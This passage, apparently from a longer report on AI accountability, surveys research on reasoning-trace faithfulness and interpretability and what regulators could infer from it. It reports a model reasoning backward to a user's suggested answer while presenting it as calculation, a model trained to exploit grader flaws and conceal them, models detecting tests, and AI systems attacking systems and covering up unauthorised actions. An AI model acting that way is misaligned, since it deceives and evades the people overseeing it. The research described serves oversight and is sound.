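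A safer law would forbid nationality from affecting decisions and leave the wording of traces alone. It could also require companies to keep the original traces and disclose any training that rewarded or penalised their content. A company that does not want customers to read crude or offensive reasoning can show them an edited summary without training the model on it, but the summary is a worse record than the original trace. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that summarising can remove doubts and corrections and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

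### Where traces are informative

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that reasoning traces can be informative. CoT stands for "chain of thought", another name for a reasoning trace. The paper compares the trace to scratch paper. A person can answer an easy question without writing anything, but needs paper to multiply two long numbers. Similarly, a model can do only a limited amount of calculation before producing the next word, so on a hard problem it has to write down intermediate results and build on them.

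On this view, Anthropic's hints were too easy, because a model can use "the answer is A" without writing about it. METR replaced the multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems that the models could not solve or guess, and wrote clues of varying difficulty. One clue was an email exchange containing a puzzle about a donkey eating pasta and a remark that adding 4 to the puzzle's solution gives the answer to the mathematics problem.

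METR counted a reasoning trace as unfaithful only if it neither mentioned the clue nor showed the main steps of working it out. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without written reasoning, METR found three traces that were plausibly unfaithful. Even when a trace did not mention an easy clue, a second model could usually detect from the rest of the trace that the first had used one. Overall, the second model correctly flagged 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that did not.

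The detector would still raise many false alarms where misconduct is rare. If 100 of 10,000 answers relied on a forbidden clue, it would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 376 others. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues reliably, and the prompt may have made them mention the clues more often.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reviews research that supports the idea behind the scratch paper. Monitors find an influence more easily when it shapes the intermediate reasoning than when it mainly affects the final answer. A complicated plan to cheat should therefore be easier to spot in a trace than a simple bias, because a model needs no intermediate steps to favour an applicant of one nationality or agree with a user about refugees.

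A reader also has to understand the trace. Li and colleagues gave a panel of three language models some code, another model's analysis of the code's security flaws, and the correct answer. The panel judged 42% of the analyses accurately, less than the 53% it would have scored by calling every analysis correct. In one analysis, a model claimed that hidden characters in a text would overflow the computer's memory. The panel unanimously accepted this, but the trace contained everything needed to find the mistake, and a human expert could see that the functions involved all stop at the same character.

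### What a user and a regulator may infer

A user can check the page a citation points to and look for mistakes in the steps of a trace. If the trace relies on a wrong date, that is a good reason to doubt the answer. But a trace that looks sound does not show that the answer is right or that the user's profile played no part in it. To test roughly whether the profile mattered, the user can switch personalisation off, ask the same question several times, and compare the answers with the original.

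A regulator can infer more if it can obtain the original traces and rerun the model. Suppose the company that uses a language model to assess drivers' appeals rejected one, and the trace cites the driver's nationality. That justifies an investigation but does not prove that nationality affected the decision, because the model might have rejected the appeal anyway. The regulator could run the same appeal 100 times with the nationality in the file and 100 times without it. If the model rejected it 60 times with the nationality and 40 times without, the nationality very probably made a difference, even if most of the traces never mentioned it.

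The company might reply that it had searched a million traces and found no mention of nationality. That search tests what the traces contain, but the defence also assumes that a trace would mention nationality whenever nationality mattered. The hint tests give a regulator good reason to doubt this assumption, especially if the company trained the model to keep its traces clean. Li and colleagues propose a reporting standard that would require the company to disclose the assumption. Anyone who draws a conclusion from traces would have to specify whether they examined the originals or summaries, and which steps in their argument they had tested and which they had assumed.

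As with the moderation classifier, reruns can reveal only the causes that someone thinks to test. If the model had reacted to the driver's spelling and nobody had tested for that, the spelling might still appear in a trace. If it did not, the regulator would need another way to find the cause, such as examining the model's internal computations.

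## Reading the internal workings of large models

Anyone with a copy of a language model can record every number it computes while it writes an answer. If a driver's spelling influenced the model that rejected their appeal, an investigator could in principle find this in the numbers, even if the reasoning trace never mentioned it. But there are billions of numbers, and none has a label. Anthropic's interpretability team writes on its research website, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that "nobody really knows how [large language models] work internally".

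*Mechanistic interpretability* is research that explains a model's behaviour in terms of its internal computations. The explanation methods SHAP and LIME only compare a model's inputs with its outputs, so they need no access to these computations.

### From numbers to concepts

A language model processes text in layers, each containing thousands of units called neurons. Each neuron combines numbers from earlier in the model into a new number, its *activation*. Researchers first hoped to find out what each neuron responds to. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls a famous neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Many other neurons seemed just as confusing.

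The usual explanation is *superposition*. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a pattern across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many patterns. Suppose a tiny model has two neurons and needs to represent three topics:

| Topic | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Football | 1 | 0 |
| Cooking | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Weight loss | −0.5 | −0.87 |

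Each row is a direction that can be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper. Multiplying each activation by the corresponding number in a topic's row and adding the results gives a score for how strongly that topic is present. A text about football produces the activations (1, 0), which score 1 for football and −0.5 for each of the other topics. If the model discards negative scores, it identifies the topic correctly. But a researcher who looked only at neuron 1 would see it react to all three topics.

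This works only if few topics occur together. A text about football and cooking produces (0.5, 0.87), which scores about 0.5 for each topic instead of 1. A text about all three topics produces (0, 0), the same as a text about none of them.

Researchers call a direction that corresponds to a concept a *feature*. They have two main ways of finding the features in a real model.

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. To build one for harmful requests, researchers collect examples of harmful and harmless requests, record the activations for each, and look for the direction that best separates the two groups. Probes take little compute to train, but researchers have to know what they are looking for. A probe can show that a model has some information, but not that the model uses it. For example, a probe might find a driver's nationality in the activations of a model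 that ignored nationality when it judged the driver's appeal.

A *sparse autoencoder* looks for features without labelled examples. It is a second, smaller network that learns a long list of directions and tries to rebuild the model's activations from only a few of them at a time. Training it means minimising

‖x − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

Here x is the list of activations, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is the strength of that feature, which cannot be negative. The first part measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilds the activations. The second part penalises it for using many features, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In the tiny model, the autoencoder could rebuild the football text perfectly from football at strength 1, or from football at strength 2 and the other two topics at strength 1 each, because both add up to (1, 0). The strengths total 1 in the first case and 4 in the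 second, so the first has the smaller penalty, and it is the right answer.

The penalty also pushes the strengths slightly below their true values. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues) presents a variant designed to reduce this bias.

Researchers then label each feature, usually by reading the texts in which it is strongest. To test whether a feature matters, they strengthen or suppress it while the model runs and check whether the output changes. This is called an *intervention*. If an investigator suppressed the nationality feature and a rejected appeal then succeeded, that would be much better evidence than a probe could give. If the appeal still failed, the result would be harder to interpret, because other features might carry the same information.

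### How Claude 3.5 Haiku got from Dallas to Austin

In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing how features affect one another while a model produces a single answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's small commercial model.

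Their first example is the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. It might also have memorised a similar sentence. The researchers investigated in four steps:

1. *Build a readable substitute.* They trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder to reproduce what Haiku's neurons compute, using 30 million features. On average, about 235 of these are active for each word or part of a word.
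2. *Draw an attribution graph.* This is a diagram of the features that were active for the sentence, with arrows showing how much each one strengthened or weakened the others. Even a short text can produce millions of arrows, so software removes the least important ones.
3. *Label and group the features.* The researchers did this by hand, and ended up with groups such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".
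4. *Intervene in the real model.* The graph describes the substitute, which may not work in the same way as Haiku.

The graph showed the two-step route. The "Dallas" features activated "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" led to "Austin". It also showed a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model was using a shortcut as well.

When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features in Haiku, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, it gave answers that were not capitals. They then replaced the "Texas" features with California features taken from a similar sentence about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. A model that had only memorised a sentence about Dallas would not be expected to change its answer in this way, so this is good evidence that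 Haiku used the state as an intermediate step.

### How much stayed unexplained

The substitute did not reproduce everything that Haiku's neurons computed, and its average error was 21.7% on a standard measure. The graphs represent what is missing as "error nodes", which influence the answer but cannot be interpreted. In one test, the researchers used a sentence with scrambled spelling and capitals to ask Haiku to write malware, and it refused. Almost every node for the scrambled words was an error node, so they could not trace the refusal to its source. People who try to get past a platform's moderation often write similarly.

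The method also leaves out *attention*, the mechanism by which a model moves information from one word to another. The graphs show what information moved but not why. When the researchers asked Haiku in which of three years the Second World War ended, the graph showed that it answered "B" because it had identified B as the correct option. The graph did not show the more important step, how the model identified 1945 as the correct year. The same problem might arise with a model that chooses whether to "uphold" or "reject" an appeal.

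Interventions only roughly confirm the graphs. Ameisen and colleagues could predict fairly well how changing a feature would affect the model a few layers later, but much less well how it would affect the model many layers later. The labels given to features can also be wrong. The researchers thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it detected a number ending in 6 being added to a number ending in 9. They could discover that mistake because they could test every possible sum, whereas a feature labeled as detecting insults can't be tested on every possible insult.

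Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these explain only a small part of what the model did. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's plain-language summary, reports that understanding the graph for a prompt of only a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort. At three hours each, one full-time researcher could explain the answers to fewer than 600 such prompts a year.

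### Catching a model that reasons backwards

The same methods can sometimes show that a model's written reasoning is false. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and added that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku cannot easily calculate this cosine, but it wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5.

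A reader of that text would think the model had calculated the cosine first. The attribution graph showed that it had worked backward, dividing the user's 4 by 5 to get 0.8 and presenting that as the calculated cosine. When the researchers suppressed the features for "4" or "divide by 5", the model's output moved away from 0.8.

The researchers also changed the number that the user suggested, and Haiku's working consistently led to the new number. An outsider could have run that test without seeing inside the model and learned that the answer depended on the suggestion. The graph also showed how the model reached the answer, but not why it relied on the suggestion at all, because that depends on attention. The researchers also suspected what they would find before they looked, which an investigator often would not.

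A regulator might want to know whether a chatbot has a persistent tendency that its maker has not disclosed, and another of their experiments comes closer to testing this. Colleagues at Anthropic had deliberately trained a model to exploit known flaws in the software that graded its answers, and had penalised it for talking about those flaws. One flaw was a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that represented the flaws. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tested, but in only one case when they presented the same sentences outside a conversation. When they suppressed this feature and several related ones, the probability that the model would begin such a verse fell from about 48% to 12%.

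The suppression shows that the features contributed to the behaviour, and the count across conversations shows that they were not specific to one prompt. But the team knew about the planted goal from the start, so the experiment shows only that someone who already suspects a particular hidden tendency may be able to confirm it. It does not show that they would have discovered the tendency without that suspicion.

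### Google DeepMind's negative results

Sparse autoencoders were meant to help with this kind of discovery. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested them on the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike the training examples. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that the autoencoders did worse than simple probes, which also needed much less compute. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

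This test favoured probes, since the researchers knew what they wanted to detect and had labelled examples of it. An investigator who does not know why a model rejects certain appeals cannot train a probe to detect the reason. Autoencoders could still be useful in that case, but only if the model actually uses the features they find.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial data whose true features they had chosen. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore score well on its training objective while missing most of the features it is meant to find. Artificial data may differ from a real model's activations, but nobody knows a real model's true features, so nobody can count how many an autoencoder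 misses.

Even accurate features may be too narrow to be useful. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active in all twelve. They found none, because the substitute had split this simple concept into several more specific ones. If a regulator asked whether a model had a feature for nationality, the company might likewise truthfully say no, even if the model had fifty features for particular nationalities.

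In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. It now chooses specific safety problems and measures progress by results on related tasks.

### The case for optimism

In autumn 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped discover the evidence for superposition, now believes that he and others misread it. He thinks a neuron that seems to respond to unrelated things usually started with one idea and then came to respond to related ones. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself".

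In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons. He estimates from preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a newer open-weight model, that about 90% of its neurons have one main job and 7% have two related ones, leaving only 2–4% unexplained. These figures count each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

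His colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) tested the idea on another Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. When they switched off the weakest 92% of certain neurons' activations, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. These neurons therefore affected the model's predictions mainly through a small number of strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe. AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a short description of each. Using only a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with predictions based on its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

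Agents that write the descriptions could greatly reduce the labour that attribution graphs required. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, also provides some support from outside Goodfire. It examines what neurons add to a model's output instead of only what activates them. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in a Llama model added the name "John" for two subjects with little in common, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel.

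### Why readable parts may not be enough

Shone and Dunlap also found that a model usually gets a fact wrong only after many neurons are changed. Someone could therefore understand every neuron involved in a decision and still struggle to explain the decision, just as an engineer can follow each line of a long program but be unable to predict what it will do.

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely. By July 2025, when Wiblin interviewed him, he expected only a partial but useful understanding. The introduction to the interview suggests that recognising 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would still help if combined with other safety methods. Nanda does not expect researchers to understand models well enough to offer the "robust guarantees" that some people want, according to a passage quoted in *Interview Neel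 Nanda on the race to read AI minds*.

Nanda said this more than a year before Goodfire published its results, which are a reason to be more hopeful about understanding the parts of a model. They do less to weaken his point about guarantees, because a guarantee has to cover unusual inputs and the descriptions of neurons come mostly from ordinary text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a pseudonymous reply to Goodfire, adds that nobody outside the large AI companies knows whether the techniques work on those companies' unpublished models, though the writer expects at least some to carry over.

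Other researchers use a second model to describe the first model's activations in ordinary language, which would be the most convenient kind of explanation for a court. But *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay critical of the field's turn towards practical tasks, warns that these descriptions can include thoughts that never occurred in the first model. The reader also cannot tell which part of the activations a description came from. A chatbot's account of its own answer has the same weakness.

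### Tests before release and investigations afterwards

Companies already use some of these methods without fully understanding their models. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda highlights Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a model detects that it is being tested, its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it will act in ordinary use. Anthropic's researchers therefore interfered with the features linked to this detection and repeated the tests, which they could do without understanding the rest of the model.

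Anthropic's team has since changed its priorities too. It used to aim mainly at a full understanding of models, but now concentrates on research that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026). One reason is that reasoning traces are becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's traces are harder to monitor than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. This weakens METR's argument that models have to write down their steps on hard problems, and makes it more important to monitor activations directly.

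Another reason to study a model's internal workings is closer to accountability. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey's team now helps investigate such incidents, looking for what the model was "thinking" and which circumstances influenced it. A court or regulator would want this kind of investigation into a particular harm after the event. But Anthropic is investigating its own models, so it has some of the same reasons to prefer a convenient explanation as a bank explaining why it refused a loan.

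Internal methods can also test whether a company has really fixed a problem. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines models that others had trained to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A behavioural test could easily miss this, because the model would appear to lack the knowledge until someone found a way round the block. Examining neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. However, neurons were usually less accurate at spotting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so a platform would have little reason to replace its moderation classifier with them.

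### What these methods could tell a regulator

Accountability requires answers about what a system was meant to do, what caused an outcome, what would have changed it, and who chose the design. Features and neurons cannot answer the first or the last, which are questions about people. They may reveal that a model pursues something its makers did not intend, but an investigator would still need the company's records to know what was intended. For the other two questions, the answer depends on how much of the model's behaviour someone wants to explain:

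| What needs explaining | What caused it? | What would have changed it? |
|---|---|---|
| One output | Sometimes, and only in part, as with Dallas | Often, if the tracing found the right features |
| A class of behaviour | Sometimes, if investigators already suspect the cause | Sometimes, as when suppressing features made the unwanted verses rarer |
| The whole model | No | No |

A regulator will often learn more by rerunning the model with different inputs than by examining its internal workings. Internal methods are most useful when reruns have shown that something is wrong but nobody can guess the cause. If a model rejected appeals from one group of drivers unusually often, an investigator could compare its activations on those appeals with its activations on other drivers' appeals. A feature for spelling mistakes might stand out, and the investigator could then correct the spelling in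 the appeals and run them again.

The studies described here examined models that process text or images, and no platform appears to have published a comparable analysis of the model that ranks its posts. X's ranker is a transformer, so the methods could in principle apply to it. Anyone could try them on the small version that X released in May 2026, though the findings might not hold for the full-size model. Labelling would also be harder, because the ranker works with numbers that represent accounts and posts instead of words. Platforms retrain their models constantly, so researchers would have to keep checking whether earlier labels still fit.

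All of these methods require access to the model's *weights*, meaning its learned parameters rather than the weights that X gives to likes and replies. A user who types questions into a chatbot cannot see activations or suppress a feature. Outsiders can repeat the experiments on Qwen and Llama because anyone can download those models, but only Anthropic can repeat the Dallas experiment on Haiku. Others can only test predictions that follow from Anthropic's explanation. For example, if Anthropic is right that Haiku works out the state first, the model should also do well with less famous cities, for which it is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

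Under the DSA, the European Commission can order a very large platform to give access to its algorithms and can appoint outside experts to examine them. The DSA does not specify whether this access includes a copy of the weights. For general-purpose models, the AI Act lets the Commission request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Companies will resist handing over weights because a leak would give competitors the whole model.

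The experts may not need to take away a copy of the model, because the company could run the analysis on its own computers while the experts chose the cases, the features to suppress and the labels to check. The company should not make those choices, because building an attribution graph involves at least as much discretion as choosing a SHAP baseline. Whoever builds the graph decides how many features to use, which to group together and which arrows to remove, so a company could leave out an embarrassing feature as one of the less important ones. The experts would also need the exact version of the model that made the disputed decision.
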